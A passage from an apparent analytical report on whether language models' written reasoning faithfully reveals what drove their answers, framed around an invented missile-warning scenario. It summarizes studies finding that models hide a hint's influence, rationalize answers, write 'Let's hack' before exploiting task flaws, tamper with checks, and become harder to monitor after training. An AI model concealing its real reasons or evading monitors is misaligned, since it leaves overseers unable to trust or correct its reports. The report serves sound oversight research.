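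Some of these hints have close counterparts in a command centre. The professor is like the senior analyst with the note, and the claim about an earlier answer is like the system's own previous assessment, which could easily remain in its input as new data arrive.

### How often models disclose what moved them

Developers' reports on their recent models differ. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well an observer can detect what a model is doing, which is related to faithfulness but not the same. Anthropic, by contrast, describes the verbalized reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of its later behaviour. Neither company gives a disclosure rate in these statements. Models with public parameters are easier to test because they tend to expose their full reasoning instead of a summary.

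In Young's early 2026 experiment, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it had changed their answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9% and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash in only 39.7%. Model size explained very little of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

Models acknowledged some kinds of hint far more often than others. They acknowledged the unauthorized answer 79.4% of the time and the grader's expectation 77.7%, but the professor only 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. This is a concern for a warning centre, because the two kinds of hint that models acknowledged least resemble its everyday inputs, expert opinions and earlier assessments.

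It also matters which text the officer sees. Young found keywords such as "professor" in about 87.5% of the influenced models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A keyword count doesn't seem enough to show this, since a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning. But the officer is no better off if brevity is the cause, because a screen listing three short reasons is much more like a final answer than like the pages of reasoning behind it.

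Earlier experiments found lower rates of acknowledgement. According to Young, Chen and colleagues (2025), whose hint categories Young adopted, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, any of which could be right.

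The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the letter. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment established that a model can give a fluent argument for an answer that has an unrelated cause.

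Hint tests can overstate how often models fail to disclose a hint's influence. A model that changes its answer for an unrelated reason, and picks at random among the other three options, will choose the hinted one a third of the time. If it doesn't mention the hint, the tester will count a failure to disclose, even though the hint had no effect. The tests may also understate the problem, because planted hints are blatant and real influences may be harder for a model to identify.

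Young's hints also all point to wrong answers. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds more widely, models disclose least about the influences that lead them to the right answer. Officers might then run many successful drills without learning what the system was relying on.

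### A mention is not always a disclosure

Measured disclosure rates depend on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search missed raised the rate to 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge gave 69.7%, which Young treats as the main result in *Lie to Me*.

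For the professor hints, the keyword search and panel together gave a disclosure rate of 97.3%, while Sonnet gave 53.9%. The search and panel counted 883 cases as disclosure that Sonnet did not, and Sonnet counted two that they did not. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet's task was to judge whether the professor's view was a reason for the answer. The choice of method can also change how models rank, as Qwen3.5-27B came first among the 12 models on one method and seventh on the other.

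In the invented case, the model might write "the senior analyst also considers an attack likely". A keyword search would count this as disclosure of the note. An officer would probably take it to mean that the analyst and the model had reached the same view separately, when the model had followed the analyst. Such a mention could do more harm than not mentioning the note, because it makes one opinion look like two. Anyone buying a system because of its disclosure rate should ask what the judge accepted as disclosure.

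### What silence is worth

When an explanation doesn't mention a factor, an officer would like to conclude that the factor played no part. How far this is justified depends on the disclosure rate, which is how often explanations include the factors that drove the answer. Suppose that before reading the explanation, the officer thinks there is a 20% chance that the senior analyst's note drove the model's figure. Suppose also that the disclosure rate is 25%, and that explanations never include a factor that played no part.

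Over 1,000 assessments of this kind, the note drives 200. The model discloses it in 50 of these and keeps silent in 150. In the other 800 the note played no part, and the model does not mention it. So the model is silent 950 times, and in 150 of those the note was nevertheless responsible:

150 / 950 ≈ 16%

Silence has lowered the chance only from 20% to 16%. At a disclosure rate of 90%, the model keeps silent about the note in 20 of the 200 cases, and the result is 20 / 820, or about 2%. In general, if *p* is the chance beforehand and *d* is the disclosure rate,

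P(factor drove the answer | model is silent) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With Young's overall rate of 69.7%, the 20% probability would fall to 7%. With the 35.5% rate for hints about an earlier answer, it would fall only to 14%. If the officer sees only the final text, and the model mentions the factor there 28.6% of the time, it would fall to about 15%.

The uncertainty also grows with the number of factors that could have driven the figure. With five independent factors, each with a 20% chance of having driven it, the chance that at least one did is 67%. If the model mentions none of them, that chance falls to 58% for a model that discloses the factors driving its answers 25% of the time, and to 12% for one that discloses them 90% of the time.

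The calculation so far treats a mention of the note as conclusive because it assumes that the model never names a factor that had no influence. Suppose instead that the model mentions the note in 10% of the cases where the note was not responsible. With a 25% disclosure rate, it will mention the note 50 times when the note was responsible and 80 times when it was not, so a mention raises the chance only to 38%. Testers therefore have to measure false mentions as well as omissions. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) accounted for false positives and found that reasoning models still disclosed cues significantly more often than models that do not reason at length.

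The 20% in these examples is invented, and the disclosure rates come from exam questions with planted hints. A warning centre would have to measure its own system's disclosure rate on its own kind of data before estimating how likely it is that a factor missing from an explanation still influenced the answer.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests measure the wrong thing. They argue that a model's computation is spread across a whole network, so any account of it in sentences must leave some of it out. A chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete and still describe the rest accurately.

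If a model leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, some of its attempts at the same question should mention it. To test this, they took 128 samples for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts would disclose the hint. For one small Google model and a professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 attempts. Two small Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was an answer-key tag or a pattern of black squares marking the suggested option, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of disclosure.

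An explanation that leaves out a decisive factor, such as the analyst's note, misleads the duty officer whichever name applies. The result for repeated attempts suggests that a warning system could run the model 16 times and list every factor mentioned in any run. But the list would contain more false mentions and would still miss influences like the black squares.

### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

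Another way to test faithfulness is to tamper with the written reasoning. If the answer stays the same after the tester removes or falsifies a step, it probably did not depend on that step. Lanham and colleagues (2023), whose experiments Young summarizes, had Claude models write out their reasoning. The researchers then cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and had the model answer from the altered text. They found that the written reasoning affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

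In the invented case, a tester could change "the heading points towards the United States" to "the heading points out to sea" in the model's full reasoning. If the model continues from the edited text and still writes 80%, the sentence about the heading did not affect the answer.

Later experiments have tested which parts of the reasoning influence the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes one in which researchers corrupted steps at different points in the chain. Corrupting a step no longer affected the outcome 70% to 85% of the way through, when the model had in effect settled on its answer. A hurried officer is most likely to read the closing passage, which may therefore have influenced the answer least.

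However, an unchanged answer is not conclusive. A model with two sufficient reasons for its answer can lose either one and still give the same answer, just as an officer with two good radar tracks does not change an assessment when one drops out. The model may also detect an inserted mistake and correct for it. Barez and colleagues describe models that corrected errors without saying so. In one example, a model miscalculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next line. Its answer was right, but following the written steps would have led to a different one.

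A changed answer does not prove much either. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced all of it with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the text had affected the answer in those cases even though it did not mention the hint. They also found that the hint can affect the answer by changing what the model writes.

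The analyst's note might act in this way by leading the model to write a page on all the evidence for an attack and nothing on space launches or tests. This one-sided page could then produce the 80%. If a tester deleted the page, the figure would fall, so the reasoning would pass the tampering test. But an officer reading the page would not know that the note had made it one-sided.

### Rationalization without a planted hint

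Planted hints and doctored reasoning are artificial, so tests that use them may not show whether stated reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) examines this with pairs of plain factual questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A model that reasons from the facts should answer yes to one question and no to the other.

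They put 4,834 such pairs to 15 leading models and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much better on one version than on the other and its mistakes matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. The worst model, GPT-4o-mini, was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 was unfaithful on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on two pairs, or 0.04%.

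For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reasoned from hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it ignored hemispheres and again answered no, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable by itself, so a reader would have to compare the two to see that the model applied whichever standard supported a no.

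Arcuschin and colleagues considered whether the models had recalled different facts for different wordings. They acknowledge that they have not settled the direction of causation. But in some of the unfaithful pairs, the models used the same facts both times and changed only the argument, which a difference in recall cannot explain. The researchers also found signs of the leaning inside the models before the reasoning began.

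The low rates for the better models are good news, but the test catches only one kind of bias, on questions with known answers and under deliberately strict criteria. A model could pass it and still follow the senior analyst's note every time. Arcuschin and colleagues add that unfaithfulness is harder to detect where several arguments are valid and the answer is a matter of judgement, which is true of much of a warning assessment.

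The experiment does suggest an easy check. The system can ask the model, in separate runs, for the chance that the launches are an attack and the chance that they are not. If it gives 80% for an attack and 60% for no attack, the officer knows that at least one of the arguments is unreliable. The officer learns much less if the two figures add up to 100%.

Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that written reasoning in general is often more useful for discounting an unreliable output than for certifying a correct one, because it may leave out crucial parts of the process. An officer can dismiss an assessment whose stated argument is plainly bad, but has much weaker grounds for accepting one because its argument is good.

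### Why training does not make the text a report

This is not very surprising, given how developers train models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that developers judge a chain of thought by whether the answer is right. Nothing in the training made the text a report on how the model reached its answer, but people came to treat it as one because it resembles reasoning and improves the answers.

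Evidence is mixed on whether more training of this kind helps. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* hypothesizes that rewarding models under fixed rules encourages faithful reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which rewards for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found modest gains in faithfulness that soon levelled off. They also found that when training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models' stated reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Reasoning models may well be more faithful than older ones overall, but a developer who rewards only correct answers has no particular reason to expect that improvement.

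### People misreport their reasons too

Defenders of model explanations can reply that people are no better at reporting their own reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. Turpin and colleagues found much the same thing in language models, which tended to favor an answer because of its letter but gave other reasons for choosing it. If commanders rely on analysts who cannot reliably report their own reasons, it looks inconsistent to demand more of a machine.

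The parallel is closest for post-hoc explanations. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained a choice they had already made, as a model does when the officer types "why?" after seeing the 80%. A chain of thought is more like a person thinking out loud, a comparison that *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws because in both cases the intermediate steps feed back into the reasoning. The tampering experiments suggest that this feedback does occur, but only partially.

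The objection is right about introspection, but commanders do not rely on an analyst's introspection alone. They can question the analyst, they know how the service trained that person, and they may have years of experience with the analyst's judgement.

A general on the conference call might ask whether the analyst had read the senior colleague's note before reaching a view, and could check the answer against access logs and with other people in the room. The analyst may still be wrong about how much the note mattered, but if the analyst had read it, the general knows to discount the agreement between the two. A model can answer questions too, but its answers are more text of the same uncertain faithfulness. They may also shift towards what the questioner suggests, as five AI assistants consistently did in research Young cites. A sceptical general might therefore get the model to lower its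 figure without giving it any new evidence.

A model is easier to examine than a person in one respect. Testers can remove the note and run the assessment again, which they could not do with an analyst because nobody can forget a colleague's opinion on request. If the figure repeatedly falls from 80% to 35% when the note is removed, the officer has learned, without relying on any explanation, that the note mattered.

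This kind of check soon requires a lot of computation. With 20 items of input, there are 20 ways to remove one item and 190 ways to remove two, but more than a million possible combinations. A command centre could run the single removals in parallel and would probably catch a decisive note, but it might miss the influence of two reports if either alone would produce the same answer. Removing items also could not remove a bias that the model learned in training, such as the leaning towards yes or no that Arcuschin and colleagues found, because no item contains it.

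Training gives human analysts less of an advantage than it seems. Intelligence services teach analysts to state their assumptions and consider other explanations, which makes their reports easier to challenge but doesn't give them access to their own minds. Developers can train models more directly to disclose what influenced their answers. Arcuschin and colleagues cite one such method that cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava warn that such training may reward models for mentioning hints rather than for reflecting what drove the decision. A model that learned to mention every hint, whether or not it used it, would have a high disclosure rate, but its mentions would reveal little about what influenced its answers.

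The remaining option is to judge by the record. Colleagues may know that one analyst always expects the worst and that another defers to senior officers, and they correct for it. A model could have a much larger record than any analyst, built from thousands of exercises in which testers vary the notes, the headings and the alert states and log what it discloses. But that record would apply only to the version tested. Young's disclosure rates differ by 15 points between two DeepSeek models and by 12 between two from the Qwen family, and OpenAI's report of lower monitorability in Astra shows that a newer model can be harder to monitor than an older one. A general can still rely on what he knows of an analyst who returns from leave, but after a software update, testers would have to measure the model's disclosure rate again before an officer could infer anything from what it doesn't disclose.

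## When a written chain of thought is informative

Most of the evidence for unfaithful reasoning comes from hints that a model can use without working anything out. If a prompt includes a professor's preference for answer C, the model can immediately answer C without mentioning the professor. But to solve a problem with many steps, the model may need to write some of them down. When it does, the text has to contain information that the answer depends on.

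*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's need to think out loud from its propensity to do so. When a model needs to write out its reasoning, that reasoning is part of how it reaches the answer. A model may also write reasoning that is true and relevant when it could have given the same answer without it. The best argument that explanations answer the opacity objection is that a hard assessment needs written reasoning, so an officer who reads it sees part of what produced the answer.

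### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

The argument depends on the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer runs each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. The model writes a token at the top of the stack, and information can get back to the bottom only through the written tokens.

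A model with *L* layers can therefore carry out a chain of about *L* dependent steps before it has to write a token. If it writes *T* tokens, the longest possible chain grows to about *L* × *T* steps. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 100,000 steps instead of 100, and any chain much longer than 100 steps has to pass through the text. Someone multiplying 4,738 by 926 on paper similarly depends on what they have written, and changing a partial product would change the result.

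Korbak and colleagues think that current models by default use words in a chain of thought as people do, because training on human writing gives them a strong tendency to do so. They do not claim that people can always understand a chain of thought, since a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. They also accept that a chain of thought may leave out some of the reasoning that mattered.

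A reasoning model's chain of thought may contain things that its final answer would not, because of how developers train the model. Developers reward final answers for seeming helpful and harmless, whereas training that rewards only correct final answers puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their task.

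### A test with clues that take work

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025, tests whether a model's written reasoning reveals more when the model needs it to reach the answer. METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, gave three models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers, which nearly ruled out the lucky guesses that can distort multiple-choice tests. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet retried 52 multiple-choice questions it had got wrong, it answered 16 correctly without any clue.

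The clues ranged from trivial to elaborate. In one, a supposed record of a code change gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To find out which clues needed written reasoning, the researchers showed each model the clues without the problem and told it to output a number immediately. If it was right at most 1% of the time, they classed the clue as needing a chain of thought. The professor's opinion was trivial for every model.

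In 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it worked the clue out. Those three may be labelling errors.

This standard is deliberately loose. In METR's illustration, a clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that it dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The reasoning passes because it includes the steps, even though the model made up the dream. That may be good enough for a safety researcher looking for suspicious behaviour, but an officer needs to know where evidence came from. Reasoning that set out the senior analyst's opinion step by step but attributed it to the satellites would also pass, and the officer would count one source too many.

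METR also tested whether a reader could detect the use of a clue without seeing the clue. The reader was o3, an OpenAI model, which saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Rates like these would make silence far more informative than the disclosure rates from hint tests. Suppose again that the analyst's note drives 200 of 1,000 assessments. The detector misses one or two of the 200 and clears about 770 of the other 800. When it finds nothing, the chance that the note was responsible is

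1.4 / (1.4 + 769.6) ≈ 0.2%

compared with 7% at Young's overall disclosure rate.

A warning centre should not expect results this good. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not use many of the clues in more than 85% of runs, so METR wrote a prompt that pushed the models to use them, which may also have led them to mention the clues more often. The detector also had an easy distinction to make, because solving a competition problem looks quite unlike counting the letters of a Latin phrase. In a warning centre, an assessment that relies on the analyst's note and one that ignores it would both be about missiles, so they would probably be harder to tell apart.

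### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI has developed a more general measurement. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability more precisely, as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. The monitor is usually another language model. Its abilities matter as much as the text does, and the paper gives the example of faithful reasoning in French, which is useless to a monitor that does not understand French. The score is a product of two rates:

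monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of this kind in 24 environments. Some add something to the input, as hint tests do, and measure whether the monitor can tell what changed the model's behaviour. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a maths problem that requires one of a handful of theorems, and measure whether the monitor can find the method in the text. The rest use tasks whose result reveals the behaviour. For example, a model that passes the checks on an impossible coding task must have tampered with them.

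The tests that give a model few ways to reach the right answer would adapt best to missile warning. Testers could design an exercise in which a model can recognize a harmless missile test only by comparing the launch times with an advance notice, and then check whether its chain of thought includes that comparison.

Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues call monitorability "quite low" with short reasoning or with actions alone. Monitorability was also very low on a test of sycophancy, the tendency of models to adjust their judgements to please the user.

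These scores do not show what a person could learn from the text, because the usual monitor was GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) comes closer by proposing scores for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning is complete), but it also relies on a language model to assign them. OpenAI's monitors are also given something specific to look for. Checking whether the senior analyst's note influenced a figure is much easier than the officer's task, because the officer may not know which of 20 inputs to suspect.

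In December 2025 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct answers, had not materially reduced monitorability in two large training runs, but warned that larger runs might reduce it. OpenAI has since released test data and code and added results to the documentation of models from o3 to GPT-5.4, so outsiders can follow the trend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that monitorability decreased from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The decrease was "substantial", according to the model's documentation as quoted by The Stack.

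The most capable model may therefore be the wrong choice for a warning centre. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing power and small loss of capability a "monitorability tax". It does not count the additional time, which is the scarcest resource during an alert.

### Which kind of reasoning a warning assessment needs

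Deciding whether a plume looks like an intercontinental missile's is a quick classification, which a trained model can probably make without writing anything, as narrow classifiers already do. If so, the model doesn't need to write "The plume matches a known missile" to reach its answer, and the argument from necessity gives no reason to trust that sentence as an account of what the model did.

Weighing conflicting reports is more demanding. Suppose that in the invented case the adversary had announced missile tests from its northern range between 09:00 and 11:00 local time (GMT+7). The satellites report the three launches at 03:10 GMT, two from the northern range and one from a base 400 km away. The model has to convert the announced window to 02:00–04:00 GMT, find that the launches fall inside it, and match two of them to the range. It then has to judge what the one unannounced launch means,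 given that the adversary has raised its alert state. A model is much more likely to need written steps for this than for the plume.

Those steps would help an officer see that the case for an attack rests mainly on a single launch. They can also expose a mistake. If the model had added the seven hours instead of subtracting them, it would have placed the test window in the afternoon and concluded that the tests explained none of the launches. An officer who spotted the wrong time would know why the 80% was probably too high.

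Testers can adapt METR's procedure to find out whether a model needs written reasoning for cases like this. They would run each case many times asking for only a figure, and many times with full reasoning. If the model outputs 80% either way, it did not need the reasoning to reach that figure. If its immediate figures scatter between 20% and 90% but settle near 80% after reasoning, the reasoning probably contributes to the answer.

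Even reasoning that passes this test can leave out a simple influence, such as deference to a senior analyst, which requires no calculation. METR expects that simple behaviours, including sycophantic answers, may leave no trace in the reasoning, and OpenAI's low score on sycophancy also suggests this. A model could write out the time conversion because it needed to, and still answer 80% instead of 50% because of the analyst's note. Its reasoning would then show the calculation without necessarily showing why it turned "one launch unexplained" into 80%.

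Time limits make this worse. The Defense Innovation Unit sets a five-second limit for displaying data. If a buyer applied that limit to assessments too, a model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce only 500 tokens, or roughly a page. That may be too short to work through the conflicting reports, and OpenAI's monitors had the most trouble reading short reasoning.

### Training and designs that weaken the case

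Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally lose informative reasoning. The most direct way is to reward the reasoning itself, for example for being short, inoffensive or in a particular style. The model then learns to write reasoning that earns the reward, which may be less faithful to how it reaches its answers. Korbak and colleagues do not want to rule out such training, because it could also make models reason more safely.

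Military buyers could cause this problem by asking for clarity. A contractor might try to supply the transparent logic paths that Hays recommends by having officers rate the model's reasoning, then training the model until the ratings improve. The reasoning would look clearer, but the officers would have less evidence that it produced the answer.

The same parameters usually produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to please people may indirectly change the reasoning too. If training rewards only correct answers, the reasoning may drift away from readable English, because nothing in the reward keeps it readable.

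New model designs weaken the argument more fundamentally because they reduce the need to write. Some experimental models reason in lists of numbers that never become words. A looped Transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. If it runs 100 layers eight times, it can carry out about 800 dependent steps without writing anything, so it needs to write out its reasoning for fewer problems.

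Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped Transformers in Astra. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read any of the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of Korbak's co-authors, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

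Researchers have begun to measure how informative a written chain of thought is. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that corrects for answers the model would have got right anyway. Suppose a model passes a test 30% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. At least half of its passes with the hint are then due to the hint. A monitor that attributes 40% of all passes with the hint to the hint scores 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Without the correction it would score only 0.4, making the reasoning look less informative than it is.

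### Raw reasoning and summaries

METR ran its detector on the models' full reasoning, but an officer may see only a summary. In the example of the announced tests, a summary might read "test notice does not explain the launches", which omits the wrong time conversion that an officer could have caught in the full text. METR's 99.3% therefore cannot be assumed to hold for summaries, and neither METR nor OpenAI reports how much a monitor could still detect from one.

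Buyers may not have access to a model's full chain of thought. When OpenAI compared its models with those of other developers, it used three whose full reasoning is accessible: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking. Outsiders cannot run the same test on reasoning that a developer withholds.

Asking the model follow-up questions only partly makes up for this. OpenAI asked its models questions such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. Monitors improved when they could read the new reasoning the models wrote before replying, and improved less when they saw only the replies. OpenAI concludes that the models are not forthcoming in their answers to users but disclose more in their reasoning. These results are preliminary, but if they hold up, an officer who types "why?" and sees only the reply is missing the more informative part of what the model wrote.

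Korbak and colleagues fear that showing everyone a model's raw reasoning would put developers under pressure to make it look safe and to avoid legal or reputational trouble, which could make the reasoning less informative. They don't recommend for or against showing it. A military buyer could avoid some of this problem by storing the raw reasoning for testers and investigators, and by forbidding the developer to train the model on anyone's opinion of it. Officers might still see summaries during an alert, but testers could check in advance what the summaries tend to leave out.

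### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers and collected their reasoning. This setting is closer to nuclear decisions than maths problems are. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pairing and one for each model against a copy of itself. The models chose policies and did not interpret sensor data, but on every turn they also had to predict the adversary's next move, which resembles judging intent in a warning assessment.

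A turn had three phases:

1. In the reflection phase, the model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own abilities.
2. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next action and gave a level of confidence.
3. In the decision phase, it chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ, and explained how the action related to its forecast.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Once a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would make it one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible learned that it was an accident.

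The models produced about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or roughly 1,200 words per model per turn. GPT-5.2's actions matched its public signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. These figures measure honesty towards the opponent, not the faithfulness of the private reasoning. A model that bluffs in public and accurately explains the bluff in private has a low match rate but faithful reasoning. Assessing faithfulness requires comparing the private reasoning with the action.

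A model's written reasoning sometimes fits its actions well. When GPT-5.2 was losing on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" and chose a limited nuclear strike. Claude wrote that a threat against cities would demonstrate resolve without the use of strategic weapons, and it never went beyond that threat in any game.

At other times the text contained a warning that had little apparent effect. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, and threatened strategic strikes on the same turn. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of crying wolf might conceal a real strategic strike, but predicted only a lesser nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. Someone checking Gemini's text would have found the danger mentioned, but the mention did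 not show that Gemini had given it much weight.

In another game, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical strikes and described it as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule escalated the move to strategic nuclear war. A reader who saw only the description and the outcome could easily mistake the description for a false explanation. Even Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, although the main text attributes both of its all-out wars to accidents. Anyone who compares a model's reasons with its behaviour needs a record of what it chose as well as what happened.

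### What the rationales can prove about escalation

Payne asks whether the stated reasons informed the decisions or only rationalized them. His main argument that they informed the decisions is that the models wrote their reflections and forecasts before deciding, and the simulation passed this text word for word to the decision phase. He adds that some of the reasoning matched behaviour over many turns, as with Claude's limit on escalation.

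The order shows that the reflections were not justifications for an action already written, but it does not show that the action depended on them. A prior leaning towards escalation could have produced both the grim reflection and the aggressive move, much as a leaning towards yes or no shaped the arguments in Arcuschin's experiment. The private rationales are weaker evidence than the reflections. Payne lists them after the choice of action within the same phase, and if the models wrote them in that order, they are post-hoc explanations.

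The prompts also supplied some of the reasons. When a model's action was at least as severe as the one it expected from its opponent, the instructions told it to explain why it accepted the risk, given the stakes, so the models unsurprisingly discussed stakes in their rationales. One scenario told the models that "the window for preemptive action is closing rapidly", and Gemini wrote "The window for preemptive action is closing" when it launched all-out war on turn 4. The scenario may have moved Gemini to attack, but Gemini could have written the same sentence if it was merely repeating its instructions.

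A written rationale is more credible when the model's behaviour changes with the factor it cites. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, and its rationales in the deadline games refer to the lack of time. Both the text and the behaviour therefore suggest that time pressure increased escalation. Payne acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the deadline, because the deadline games also used different scenarios, including one in which defeat meant the destruction of the regime. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate that effect.

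The text may also omit an important cause. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games because its training had rewarded answers that people judged harmless, though he concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The rationales he quotes give strategic reasons, such as preserving an alliance and keeping nuclear risks contained. If he is right, the model's own account left out the underlying cause, which he found by comparing games.

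Payne's published text contains the models' answers to set questions, not their raw reasoning, so OpenAI's finding about unforthcoming answers may apply to it. The games also cannot show whether the models needed to write so much, because the models completed all three phases on every turn. Payne's code is public, so other researchers could run two tests that his design lacks. They could let the models act without reflecting first. They could also tamper with the text, as Lanham and colleagues did, and replace a forecast of restraint with a forecast of nuclear attack just before the decision phase.

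## Explanations of assessments made from sensor data

A warning assessment starts with numbers, whereas the models in Payne's simulated crises received every fact in words. An infrared frame is a grid of brightness readings, and software has to recognize a missile in that grid before anyone can describe it.

When a model assesses text, its explanation can quote the evidence. If the model relied on an intelligence report, the officer can read the quoted passage and judge whether it points to an attack. An explanation of an assessment made from sensor data, such as "The plume matches an intercontinental missile," is harder to judge because it doesn't show how the detector found the match. The detector might have used how quickly the plume brightened, how long it burned, or a combination of hundreds of readings that has no name. The explanation would be the same if the detector had learned to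 respond to a sensor flaw common to most of its recordings of missile tests.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network for classifying X-rays that was picking up on the word "portable" in the images. The word identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's body. A commentary for the European Leadership Network describes a hypothetical nuclear case in which a deep-learning system makes a false detection whose cause nobody can trace, though some people suspect a routine submarine drill combined with odd atmospheric conditions. The commentary calls for a moratorium on neural networks in critical NC3 systems until the technology is fully explainable.

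How much a language model can explain depends on its place in the system. In the invented case, the three reasons on the officer's screen could come from any of these designs:

- Separate software analyses the satellite data and outputs 80%, and a language model puts the result into words.
- A single model takes in the infrared frames and the intelligence reports, and writes both the 80% and the reasons.
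- Conventional detectors produce short written reports, and a language model reasons from these to the 80%.

### A language model describing a separate detector

Suppose the separate software outputs only "attack likely, 80%". The language model can report that figure accurately, but it has no access to the calculation behind it. If it adds that the plume matches an intercontinental missile, that is a guess about what such software usually responds to. If it also has the intelligence reports, it may cite the adversary's alert state, which the software never processed. The software remains just as opaque, and the fluent explanation hides this from the officer.

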